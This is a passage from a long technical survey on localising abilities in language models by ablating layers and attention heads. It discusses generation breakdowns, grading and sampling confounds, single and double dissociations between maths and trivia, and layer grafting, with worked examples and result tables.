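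Some sharp changes remain under continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models trained from different random starting points, which tended to end up either good or bad at a task, with few in between. The two groups remained under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also defends emergent abilities against the argument that the choice of metric creates them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation on which scores jumped even with partial credit. A sharp drop after an ablation could therefore be real, and a researcher can check by rescoring the same replies with partial credit.

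### Demands unrelated to the ability

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with young children, who may fail a test because they misunderstood the question or couldn't hold back their first response. Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary demand is anything a task requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure.

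They gave 13 open models two kinds of reasoning problem and had the models either write the answer or choose between fixed answers by likelihood. The problems were digit patterns to continue and trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. The tempting answer is $3, but the coat costs $1.50. The advantage of choosing over writing tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for the digit patterns but not for the trick questions, and the Pythia models did not show it. In OLMo 7B, the ability to continue digit patterns also appeared earlier in training when the model only had to choose.

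If writing is harder for weak models, and ablation weakens a model, a generative test will exaggerate the damage. This is an argument by analogy, since Hu and Frank did not ablate any models. A small model has learned to use all its layers, whereas an ablated model has lost a layer that the others were trained to work with. The ablated model could therefore write much worse or much better than a small model with the same knowledge.

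What counts as an auxiliary demand is also debatable. Hu and Frank point out that a model's probabilities are the same whether it writes or chooses, and that a correct answer may rank above the alternatives but still be too improbable for the model to write. They regard choosing as the purer test in that case. But someone who can pick the capital of Australia from a list but can't name it knows less than someone who can do both, so the extra demand of writing is partly a demand for more knowledge. Hu and Frank also cite a study in which models were instead better at writing than at choosing, perhaps because its wrong options were deliberately difficult.

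Work on linguistic ability makes a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) follows Hu and Levy (2023) in treating a model's probabilities as a reflection of its competence and its replies to prompts as a reflection of its performance. A researcher who wants to know where a model stores an ability is studying competence, and a written answer is indirect evidence of it. An engineer who plans to use the pruned model cares about performance, so for that purpose a failure to write the answer counts as damage.

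### Replies that break down

The most obvious auxiliary demand is producing readable text. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and measured how repetitive the replies became. They used the rate at which four-token sequences recur and Self-BLEU, which rises as generated texts overlap more with each other. Removing early or late layers harmed the text most.

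In some cases, removing a layer damaged both the text and the score. Without layer 2, Qwen repeated itself more and its scores fell sharply, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether it could still reason. Removing layer 24 of Mistral also caused a large rise in repetition, but with no matching fall in scores. When Shrestha and colleagues read the replies, they found that the model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling.

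By contrast, the text stayed largely intact near the layers where Qwen's and Llama's maths and coding scores fell most, as in the fluent but wrong solution that Qwen wrote without layer 23. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because a model that writes normally and gets the sums wrong has not failed for lack of fluency. Repetition measures can't detect every fault in writing, though, since a reply can be fluent and varied but answer a different question.

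Longer reasoning leaves more room for this kind of failure. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* describes pruned models that reached a promising intermediate result, then got stuck rechecking ideas they had already ruled out. Shrestha and colleagues reply that such loops do not fully explain the loss of reasoning. The findings are compatible, since loops could be the main problem in long chains of reasoning and wrong calculations in short ones.

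The best support for the objection comes from *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which studied pruned models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models could still largely reach correct answers, but they increasingly failed to stop. To test whether they had lost the signal to stop, the researchers gave them the original model's complete solutions and measured the probability they assigned to the end-of-reasoning marker where the original model had placed it. The signal was mostly intact after moderate pruning but weakened when pruning had removed 70% of the weights.

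When generating freely, the pruned models increasingly went back over earlier reasoning, so they often never reached a stopping point. A benchmark with a length limit would mark these replies wrong, and a researcher could mistake the result for a loss of mathematical ability. This doesn't establish how often the problem occurs after removing one layer, on problems as short as those in GSM8K.

Broken text can also undermine claims about much smaller parts of a model. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) ablated induction heads, which help a model continue patterns it has seen earlier in the prompt. Removing three or more heads cut recall, the share of patterns the model detected, by about 76%. The paper concludes that these few heads account for most of the model's ability to recognise patterns. But it also reports that ablating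 them easily breaks Llama-3.1-8B's output, and broken output would score badly even if the model still recognised the patterns.

### Arithmetic with a single token

Shrestha and colleagues answered the objection with a test that uses only the first token of the model's answer. They gave the models 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", restricted the output to the digits 0 to 9, and counted an answer as correct if the right digit was the most probable. A model could not fail by rambling, looping or using the wrong format, and earlier mistakes in its own output could not affect the answer.

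Removing layers still lowered accuracy. In Llama, removing single layers near the middle lowered both accuracy and the probability of the correct digit, and removing roughly the same layers lowered GSM8K scores. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models of three families, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning raised it to only 51.1%. Minitron, the half-depth Llama that had far more retraining, scored 13% on this test, compared with 58% for the full model.

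They also had Qwen2.5-7B write out its answers to the same kind of problem, which allows a direct comparison between the two formats.

| Qwen2.5-7B | First token only | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| Seven layers removed, then fine-tuned | 74% | 59% |

At every stage, the model scores about 15 points lower on written answers than on the first-token test. Pruning lowered the first-token score by 59 points and the written-answer score by 58, so generation did not exaggerate the damage when measured in points.

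Retention gives a slightly different result. Guessing among ten digits gets about 10% right, and correcting for this turns 96%, 37% and 74% into about 96%, 30% and 71%. The written scores are 84%, 73% and 83% of the corrected figures. Pruning may therefore have done some extra harm to writing that fine-tuning repaired, but most of the loss was in arithmetic. With so few problems, the extra harm could also be noise.

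These results show that pruning can damage a model's arithmetic and not only its ability to write long answers. They don't show that the missing layers are specific to arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 Python expressions that each lacked a closing bracket, and accuracy fell from 85% to 40%, then recovered to only 49.5% with fine-tuning. The same layers may serve both skills, or losing seven layers may hurt any task that requires one exact token. A control with the same layout but no calculation, such as copying a digit from the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

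The test may also be harder than the arithmetic in a GSM8K solution. To answer "(7 + 5) - 6" with its first token, the model has to work out 12 and subtract 6 before writing anything. A model that writes out its steps can do one operation at a time. An ablation that only prevents the model from combining two operations in one pass would lower the first-token score but might barely affect a written solution.

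### What the wrong answers contained

A model's GSM8K score can fall mainly for reasons other than weaker arithmetic. To find the causes, Shrestha and colleagues sampled 100 wrong answers each from the intact Qwen model and the pruned and fine-tuned one. They had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the errors into faulty reasoning, faulty arithmetic, both, or a failure of format or extraction.

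Faulty reasoning accounted for 67 of the intact model's errors and 66 of the pruned model's, while arithmetic errors alone rose from 14 to 23. Shrestha and colleagues emphasise the growing share of arithmetic errors. But the pruned model made far more errors overall, with a GSM8K accuracy of 29.4% compared with 89.4% for the intact model. Multiplying each share by the model's error rate gives a rough estimate of how often the model made each kind of error across all problems.

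| Outcome | Intact, % of all problems | Pruned and fine-tuned, % of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.4 | 29.4 |
| Faulty reasoning only | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| Faulty arithmetic only | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Format or extraction failure | 1.9 | 4.2 |

By this estimate, faulty reasoning caused about two thirds of the new failures and arithmetic errors caused about a quarter. Format and extraction failures account for only two or three of the 60 points lost, which is strong evidence that grading did not cause most of this loss.

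The estimate applies only to a model that had been fine-tuned, which probably retaught it to present an answer. Format failures could be much more common right after an ablation, when most localisation studies test their models. The categories also depend on a language model's judgement, and "faulty reasoning" could include replies that failed because of something closer to looping than to bad logic.

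### How the grader can add to the loss

Whether a program can extract an answer from a reply may depend more on the model and the benchmark than on ability. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often pattern-matching rules failed to find an answer. On ARC-Challenge, they failed on 97.6% of replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 0.0% from the 9-billion one. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, they failed on 8.1% of ARC-Challenge replies but 47.4% of those for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An ablation that disturbed a model's formatting could easily look selective if the target test had strict extraction rules and the specificity control did not.

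Extraction failures can push a score below chance. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) compares models trained on different synthetic texts and has them write answers to MMLU questions. One model scored 15.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It gave no answer to 20.6% of the questions and conflicting answers to another 16.9%. Of the replies with one clear answer, about 24% were correct, roughly what guessing would give, so the model scored below chance because it often failed to give one clear answer.

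More forgiving rules leave fewer replies unread but can hide the problem. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after a special marker, then in a box, then after "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the reply. Fewer than 0.1% of replies yielded no number. But if an ablated model is cut off mid-loop, the last number could be anything, and the program will record a missing answer as a wrong one.

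The choice of rule matters especially when a model rambles. Suppose a model correctly answers that a woman earns $18, then invents a new problem about 12 goats. A rule that takes the first stated answer will mark the response right, but one that takes the last number will mark it wrong. With the last-number rule, the Mistral model without layer 24 might have appeared to lose its mathematical ability.

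Substring matching, which Nepal and colleagues used for TriviaQA, has the opposite bias. It doesn't penalise rambling, and it can match the correct name inside another word. If the answer is Ra, the Egyptian sun god, a simple substring search will accept a reply that mentions France. Nepal and colleagues graded the maths problems with a program that extracts and checks a numerical answer, so breakdowns in the text could have lowered the models' scores more in maths than in trivia.

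Sampling can also exaggerate a loss. Nepal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%. Suppose a solution has five decisive tokens, and at each one the intact model gives 95% to the right token and 5% to a wrong one. Top-p excludes the wrong token, so the model always picks the right one. If an ablation changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, both tokens can be sampled. At this temperature, the ablated model picks the right token about 64% of the time and gets all five right only 11% of the time. If the program always took the most probable token, both models would score 100%.

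Neither score is simply the correct one, since the ablated model has become less certain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that temperature and top-p change both the accuracy of intact models and its variability, and recommends using the best settings for each model. In an ablation study, this would mean retuning the settings after each ablation, or at least checking that the main result holds under two different settings.

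A short length limit can also overstate the damage, because a damaged model that needs more words to reach the answer gets no credit. The generous limit that Nepal and colleagues set avoids most of this problem but allows more lucky matches.

### Checks that separate the causes

The easiest check is to report how often the grader found a valid answer before and after the ablation. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models respond to compressed language, shows why this is necessary. Some models seemed to do better on science questions when the language was compressed, but part of the gain came from shorter replies being easier for the grader to read. For Gemma-4-E4B, the share of readable replies rose by 38.7 percentage points. The paper does not report gains when the grader could read fewer than 95% of the original replies, and an ablation study could adopt a similar rule.

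Excluding unreadable replies instead can make an ablated model look better than it is, because such replies may be common after an ablation and may come mostly from the questions the model found hardest. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excluded them with little effect because the grader could read 98.7% of a sample of 500 replies that the researchers checked by hand. The rest contained contradictory answers, answers buried in very long text, or endless repetition.

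Researchers can instead calculate the result under several assumptions about unreadable answers. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), which compares results between languages, in turn counts them as wrong, leaves them out, credits them at the rate of guessing, and counts them all as right. For one model, about two thirds of a 13.2-point gap depended on this choice. Suppose an intact model scores 80% with 1% of its replies unreadable, and an ablated one scores 30% with 40% unreadable. The drop is 50 points if unreadable replies are wrong, about 31 if they are left out, and 11 if they are all right. A range this wide means the study has not yet measured the loss of ability.

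Reading the failures can narrow that range. The person classifying them should not know which model wrote each reply, and should include the intact model's failures, which show the problems that existed before the ablation. Useful categories include a wrong method, a wrong calculation, a correct answer that the grader missed, a loop, and a reply cut off by the length limit. Multiplying each category's share by the model's error rate, as in the table above, shows how many of the lost points each cause explains. A second grading program can check whether the first one missed answers, but it can't recover an answer that the model never wrote.

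For maths, a researcher can also mark each calculation separately, using the numbers the model had already reached. Without layer 15, the Llama model that Nepal and colleagues tested on the reading problem divided 20 by 8 and got 4, correctly multiplied 120 by 4 to get 480, and then divided 480 by 60 and got 96. It would score one out of three by this method and zero on GSM8K. A model that did every calculation correctly but then started to loop would also score zero on GSM8K, but it would get full marks by this method.

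## Using maths and trivia to locate an ability

When an ablation lowers the score on one task but not on a specificity control, researchers call the result a dissociation. Maths and trivia are a natural pair for this comparison because the model has to write its answer in both, but maths mainly requires calculation and trivia memory.

### What a dissociation can show

If an ablation harms maths but not trivia, this supports locating maths ability in the disabled part only if trivia is about as easy to disturb as maths. Suppose both tasks draw on one general resource, and maths needs 80% of it while trivia needs 40%. An ablation that cuts the resource to 60% will ruin maths and spare trivia, even though the disabled part isn't specific to maths.

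A double dissociation rules out this explanation. It requires another ablation with the opposite effect, one that ruins trivia and spares maths. Cutting a single shared resource can't produce that effect, because any cut deep enough to ruin trivia would ruin maths too. The classic human example is Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders caused by brain damage. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes people with Broca's aphasia as speaking with effort and poor grammar but understanding fairly well, and people with Wernicke's aphasia as speaking fluently but with disrupted meaning.

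Opposite symptoms still don't prove that the underlying parts are separate. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal made a language model answer like a person with one disorder or the other. The sets for the two disorders shared many heads, and removing a set found on one language task rarely had the intended effect on another.

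### Removing one layer at a time

Nepal and colleagues compared maths and trivia in four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a model distilled from a stronger reasoning model, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They zeroed each layer in turn and tested the altered model on GSM8K, TriviaQA and MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems across seven subjects and five difficulty levels.

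The drops described earlier, 60 to 80% on maths and at most 10 to 30% on trivia, followed the same pattern in nearly every version. Layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama stood out for maths, but no layer stood out for trivia. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning, unlike factual recall, depends on a few critical layers.

The problem mentioned earlier, about reading 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, is an example of the loss. The intact and ablated models followed the same plans and wrote equally clear sentences, but their numbers differed.

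| Step | Qwen, intact | Qwen without layer 23 | Llama, intact | Llama without layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading rate | 0.4 pages a minute | 0.4 pages a minute | 2.5 minutes a page | 4 minutes a page |
| Total minutes | 300 | 2,400 | 300 | 480 |
| Total hours | 5 | 30 | 5 | 96 |

The ablated models made two mistakes each, all in division, while Llama's only multiplication, 120 × 4, was correct. In these two replies, the models seem to have lost some ability to calculate but kept their ability to plan a solution, which is a narrower loss than "mathematical reasoning". Two replies are too few to confirm this, but a researcher could test it by giving the ablated models a list of bare divisions and multiplications.

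The critical layers are unlikely to be due to chance, because they were the same on both maths benchmarks, in all seven subjects and at all five levels of difficulty. However, the four versions in each model family share the same pre-training, so the results from the eight models are closer to two independent confirmations, one for Qwen and one for Llama.

Nepal and colleagues also looked at how each layer changes the model's internal vectors. They grouped the vectors for all the tokens in a text into clusters after the first layer and again after each later layer, then measured how well the two groupings *C* and *D* agreed:

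NMI = *I*(*C*, *D*) / ((*H*(*C*) + *H*(*D*))/2)

Here *I* is the information that the groupings share and *H* is the entropy of each grouping. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. On maths text, agreement fell steeply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. These ranges contain the critical layers. On trivia text, agreement barely fell.

This is weaker evidence than the ablations. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) explains that only damage can show which parts are necessary for a task, because measures of activity show only which parts are engaged in it. The texts also differed in format as well as subject. The maths text was full of formulas and the trivia text was a list of short questions and answers, so a layer that reorganises formulas could produce the same difference even if the model did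 no reasoning. Nepal and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

### Does factual recall have no critical layers?

Trivia could look more robust than maths to the removal of layers for several reasons unrelated to where a model stores facts. One is that maths answers take more steps, and a single failed step can make the whole answer wrong. If removing a layer made 20% of steps fail, one-step trivia questions would lose 20% of their accuracy, while maths problems with four to seven steps would lose 59 to 79%. That is close to the gap Nepal and colleagues found.

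Length can't easily explain why the maths losses were concentrated in a few layers, though. Trivia scores fell by similar, small amounts whichever layer was removed. If longer solutions only magnified those losses, removing almost any layer should have made maths scores collapse, but they held up for most layers. The same layers also mattered for the easiest MATH500 problems, which probably need shorter solutions. Length may deepen the drops at the critical layers, but something else has to determine which layers are critical.

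Lenient grading may also explain why trivia showed no critical layer, since a rambling reply can get credit for a lucky match. The Qwen results make this less likely. Most of the Qwen models were asked for a direct and concise answer, which leaves less room for lucky matches, and they had no critical layer for trivia either.

Differences in prompt wording can't be the main cause of the contrast between maths and trivia, because the contrast also appeared in models that had the same prompt for both. The base Llama model was given "Let's think step by step" for both tasks, and the distilled models also had a single template. However, no single model rules out every alternative. The concise Qwen models had different prompts for the two tasks, and the Llama models with matching prompts had more room to match the correct answer by luck. Asking every model for a short trivia answer and grading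 only that answer would settle the question.

Even if the trivia scores are accurate, they don't show that facts have no particular location. A model might store each fact in several layers, so that removing one layer leaves other copies intact. Or it might store each fact in one layer but spread different facts across many layers. Every fact would then have a critical layer, but TriviaQA asks about hundreds of facts, so removing any one layer would lose only a small share of the answers, and the average score would be as flat as the one observed. Maths problems don't spread out in this way, because nearly all use the same four operations. Earlier work cited by Bair and colleagues did trace individual facts to particular layers and neurons.

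A researcher could tell these two cases apart by removing layers in pairs. Suppose that removing either of two layers alone loses 20% of the answers. If the layers store different facts, each removal should lose answers to mostly different questions, and removing both layers should lose up to 40%. If the layers hold copies of the same facts, removing both should lose far more than 40%. Nepal and colleagues removed only single layers and left interactions between layers to future work.

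They also found no layer whose removal ruined performance on trivia but not on maths, so this is a single dissociation. Layer 23 of Qwen might do some general processing that trivia questions don't need. The evidence shows that maths depends on these layers much more than trivia does, but not that the layers are specialised for maths.

### Five heads for maths

Bair and colleagues looked for much smaller parts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and finding the five that matter most for maths by removing them one by one, choosing the worst and starting again takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. They found a way to do it with 100:

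1. Switch off about 2% of the heads, or roughly 20, and score the model on 100 GSM8K problems.
2. Repeat this with 100 different sets, chosen so that each head is off about equally often, which here means about twice.
3. Estimate each head's effect from the 100 scores.
4. Take the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects.

The third step uses Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most of the effects to zero. It finds the effects *x* that minimise

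(1/2*M*) ‖*y* − (β₀ + Φ*x*)‖² + λ‖*x*‖₁

where *M* is the number of evaluations, *y* is the list of scores, β₀ is the baseline score, and Φ records which heads were off in each evaluation. The last term penalises large effects, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. It gives up some accuracy for speed. In one comparison, the full search found five heads whose removal cost 55.4 points on GSM8K, and the faster method found five that cost 48.4.

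The table shows the average change in points after removing five maths heads or five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B. The figures after ± are standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Five maths heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −6.0 ± 5.8 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | +0.9 ± 3.9 |
| HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, average | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.1 |
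| MMLU alone | −0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | not reported | −1.2 ± 2.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | not reported | −2.7 ± 1.8 |

Removing five random heads shows how much damage comes from removing any five heads. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of control, comparing an intact model, a randomly damaged one and a deliberately damaged one. Here, removing the maths heads lowered the GSM8K score by almost seven times as many points as removing random heads did. On the four general benchmarks, removing the maths heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

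Ablating random heads also gives a rough idea of how easily each test is disturbed. It lowered scores by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MMLU, so a small loss on MMLU might correspond to a larger one on a written test. This comparison is uncertain because the GSM8K losses varied almost as much as their average. But a difference in fragility of that size is far too small to explain a 40-point loss.

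Other results also support the link to maths. Arithmetic requires no written solution, but ablating the heads found on GSM8K still lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 points, so long answers can't be the main reason for the loss. Ablating the heads found on Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Mean ablation, which replaces the heads' outputs with their average, still lowered scores by 36.3 points on GSM8K and 55.4 on Arithmetic, so the loss isn't merely a reaction to unusual values.

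Two of the heads, L15H13 and L16H21, account for most of the drop in the GSM8K score. Researchers studying how Llama-3.1-8B does sums had already identified both by tracing its internal computations. Bair and colleagues report that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. This match with earlier work is a good reason to trust the result, because the search used no information about what the heads attend to.

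The heads also partly match the layers that Nepal and colleagues found in the same model. L15H13 is in layer 15, where removing attention alone lowered maths scores. Layer 18's effect came almost entirely from its MLP, so a search over attention heads can't find it. The head study adds layer 16, which the layer study didn't single out.

The five heads are necessary for much of the model's maths but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly. The link between the two maths tests also does not hold in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, where removing the five heads found on GSM8K cut the GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% but the Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%. Those heads may help the model read word problems or write out solutions, but a researcher who tested only GSM8K would probably have called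 them maths heads.

### The missing written control

All four general benchmarks are multiple-choice. They show that a model without its maths heads can still recognise correct answers, but they don't test whether it can write them. The heads might therefore serve written problem-solving in general, or any task that requires exact tokens, and removing them would still barely change the general benchmark scores.

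Bair and colleagues could have checked this, since they also measured programming, rhyming and swearing. But their detailed results leave the entries blank for the maths heads on all of these tests and for the programming heads on maths. Programming would have been a particularly useful control, because the intact Llama-3.1-8B solves 68.3% of HumanEval tasks and removing five random heads lowers that by only 2.7 points, which leaves plenty of room to detect a loss.

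Indirect evidence suggests that the two main maths heads, L15H13 and L16H21, aren't crucial for programming. When each of the model's 1,024 heads was removed on its own, neither was among the five whose removal lowered the MBPP score most. Removing either one could still cause a moderate loss, and removing both could cause a larger one.

In the published results for Llama-3.2-3B, the five maths heads and L0H14, a single head described earlier, have opposite effects on GSM8K and MMLU, which is a double dissociation.

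| Benchmark | Intact | Without five maths heads | Without L0H14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 59.2 | 23.7 |

Ablating L0H14 lowers MMLU but not GSM8K, which is strong evidence that ablating the maths heads didn't lower GSM8K merely because it is the more fragile test. But L0H14 probably helps the model answer by letter, so this double dissociation separates solving maths problems from choosing letters, not maths from knowledge.

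Comparing two generative benchmarks would be more useful, but only half of that comparison exists. Removing head L0H31 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered HumanEval from 68.3% to zero but GSM8K only from 78.5% to 69.4%, so a model can lose the ability to write code while mostly keeping the ability to write out maths. The head isn't specific to programming, though, because removing it also lowers HellaSwag. The other half of the comparison would need to show that removing the maths heads leaves HumanEval mostly intact.

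### Controls that require a written answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used short written questions to look for the attention heads that let a model use information from a long text when the question and the text share no wording. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to France. A search for heads that copy words from the text can miss these heads, because the model has to connect "Eiffel Tower" with "France" to answer "Yuki".

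Their method, called LOCOS, measures how much a head raises the score of the correct answer when it reads a given position in the text:

contribution of position *j* = α*ⱼ* × (*u* · *W*ₒ*vⱼ*)

Here α*ⱼ* is the attention the head gives to the position, *W*ₒ*vⱼ* is what the head would add to the model's internal vector from that position, and *u* is the direction that makes the correct token more likely. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the sentence that contains the answer and subtracts the average total for a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. In the paper's worked example, a 12-token sentence contributes 4.7 and an average 12-token stretch elsewhere contributes 0.23, so the head gets a high score.

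Gema and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with an average query, so that the question no longer directed the heads' attention. Removing 50 heads from Qwen3-8B cut its score on NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions, from 0.401 to 0.000. The score, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with the reference answer. Removing 50 heads chosen by the best existing method left the score at 0.292, and removing random heads left it at 0.358 or higher.

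LOCOS picks heads that push the model towards the correct answer, so removing them is bound to lower scores, and the result could be circular. To test this, a control experiment removed heads that contributed just as strongly to the answer but mostly from other parts of the text. Scores stayed near the baseline, so the LOCOS heads mattered because they read the sentence that contained the answer.

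For specificity, they gave the models three kinds of question that need no text: which country a city belongs to, popular trivia such as "Who is the mother of Jesus?", and sums such as 47 + 23. Average accuracy on these stayed near its original level. They summarise the contrast in a dissociation score:

DS = (*R*₀ − *R*)/*R*₀ − (*P*₀ − *P*)/*P*₀

*R*₀ and *R* are the retrieval scores before and after the ablation, and *P*₀ and *P* are the average scores on the control questions. A value of 1 means the ablation destroyed retrieval and left the control scores unchanged. Guessing earns close to zero on the written controls, so it doesn't inflate this score as it would with multiple-choice controls.

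Maths and trivia questions are a better control than four multiple-choice benchmarks, because they show that the model can still write short factual answers and do simple sums. But the retrieval questions came with 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of text and the controls with almost none, so the heads might help the model cope with long prompts in general. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text before the sums would test that. The control questions are also very easy, so a damaged model may still get them right.

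Removing the heads also lowered scores on literal retrieval, where the answer can be copied from the text, in five of the six models. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, two other long-text benchmarks. These results support the claim that the heads help the model find information in long texts, but not that they are needed only when the wording differs.

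### Adding layers to test a location

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, tested where an ability is located by adding to a model instead of removing part of it. They compared six base models with versions trained to reason and looked for a run of neighbouring layers whose relationship to the rest of the model had changed most. They then copied that run from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, without further training, which they call a graft.

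On average, the grafts raised accuracy by 3.2 points on MATH-87, a set of 87 problems from MATH500, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the harder AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025. Equally wide grafts that didn't overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layers were 15 to 22, which include both of the critical layers found by Nepal and colleagues. This agreement is encouraging but not decisive, because the usual rule would have selected 15 of the 32 layers, and Lee and colleagues used a stricter threshold for this model.

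They used 500 TriviaQA questions as a control, and the grafts changed trivia scores by between −5.0 and +2.8 points. With 500 questions, differences of about three points can easily be noise. The control is still informative because the grafts could have changed the scores much more. In five of the six sets of models, the reasoning model was better at trivia than the instruction-tuned one by 7.6 to 21.8 points, but the grafted model stayed closer to the instruction-tuned one. They used the same lenient matching as the layer study, but asked only for the answer and limited replies to 400 tokens.

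They also checked whether the grafts helped merely by making solutions longer. They forced five of the original models to write solutions of two different lengths, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model stopped too soon. On MATH-87, the grafts beat this method in three models but did worse than the shorter forced length in the other two. On AIME, the grafts did better in four of the five. Longer solutions may therefore explain part of the gain in some models, but probably not all of it.

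Grafting layers from one model into another can reveal an ability that ablation would miss. Lee and colleagues found six consecutive layers in a medically trained Llama model that, when copied into the ordinary model, raised its accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. But replacing those layers in the medical model with the ordinary model's didn't lower its accuracy, which rose by 0.9 points. The layers carry medical ability that another model can use, but the medical model doesn't depend on them alone. The same could be true of facts, so if trivia accuracy stays flat when single layers are removed, that is weak evidence that those layers hold no facts.

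### Control scores that rise or stay the same

Removing heads can also make a model better at a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for up to three heads whose removal raised a score, then tested the effect of removing them on questions not used in the search. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, improved from 70.4% to 83.5% on Arithmetic, and Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.0% to 74.3%. Llama-3.2-3B also improved from 47.8% to 53.0% on MBPP, a programming benchmark.

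A simple mathematical model in the same paper shows one way this can happen. Suppose the correct weight for some feature is 2 on task B and 0 on task A. Training on both tasks settles on a weight of 1, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each. If one head carries only this feature, removing that head lowers the error on A to 0 and raises the error on B to 4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that ordinary training can put a feature in a head of its own, although they don't show that this happened in the real models.

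An ablation can correct some answers and spoil others, so a control score that hardly moves may hide both effects. In the study by Lee and colleagues, grafting layers 10 to 17 from a reasoning model into the medical model left its accuracy on 1,273 medical questions unchanged, but 134 answers changed from wrong to right and 134 from right to wrong. Some of these changes would have occurred anyway, because the models sampled their answers at random. A much better control would compare answers to the same questions before and after an ablation, and repeat the intact model's run to see how many answers change by chance.

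### Why an easy test still works

GSM8K is still useful for ablation studies, even though the strongest models now solve almost every problem and it no longer shows which of them is best. An ablation study compares a model with a damaged copy of itself, and a high starting score leaves more room to measure the damage. If an ablation halves a model's correct answers on 100 questions, a model that starts at 90% falls by 45 points, or almost eight standard errors, while one that starts at 20% falls by 10 points, or two standard errors. If a model starts near zero, as the Llama model in the grafting study did on AIME, the benchmark can't show the damage.

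Easier problems also worked better for finding the layers to graft. When Lee and colleagues chose the layers using MATH-87, the graft beat the average of three equally wide grafts elsewhere in five of the six models. It did so in only three models when they used AIME 2024 to both choose and test the layers, and in only one when they used AIME 2025. They suggest that problems within a model's ability show more clearly which layers it uses, though the sets of problems also differed in size and content.

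Differences in starting scores can change a study's conclusions. Bair and colleagues report that larger models tend to localise abilities more strongly, because removing five heads lowers their scores by more points. In the Llama models, the order for maths reverses if the loss is measured as a share of the original score.

| Model | Intact GSM8K score | Points lost without five maths heads | Share of score lost |
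|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% |

The smallest model lost the fewest points largely because it started with the lowest score. Comparing the share of points each model lost isn't fair either, because five heads are about 1% of the heads in the smallest model and 0.5% in the largest. It is unclear from these figures whether larger Llama models localise maths more strongly.

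If a test is too easy, it can also miss slight damage. Suppose the difficulty of the questions follows a bell curve, and an ablation lowers the model's ability by half a standard deviation. A score of 50% falls to about 31%, but a score of 99% falls only to about 97%. If the ablation lowers ability by two standard deviations, the scores fall to about 2% and 63%. The harder test then has almost no room to show further loss, so the easy test is better for telling severe losses apart.

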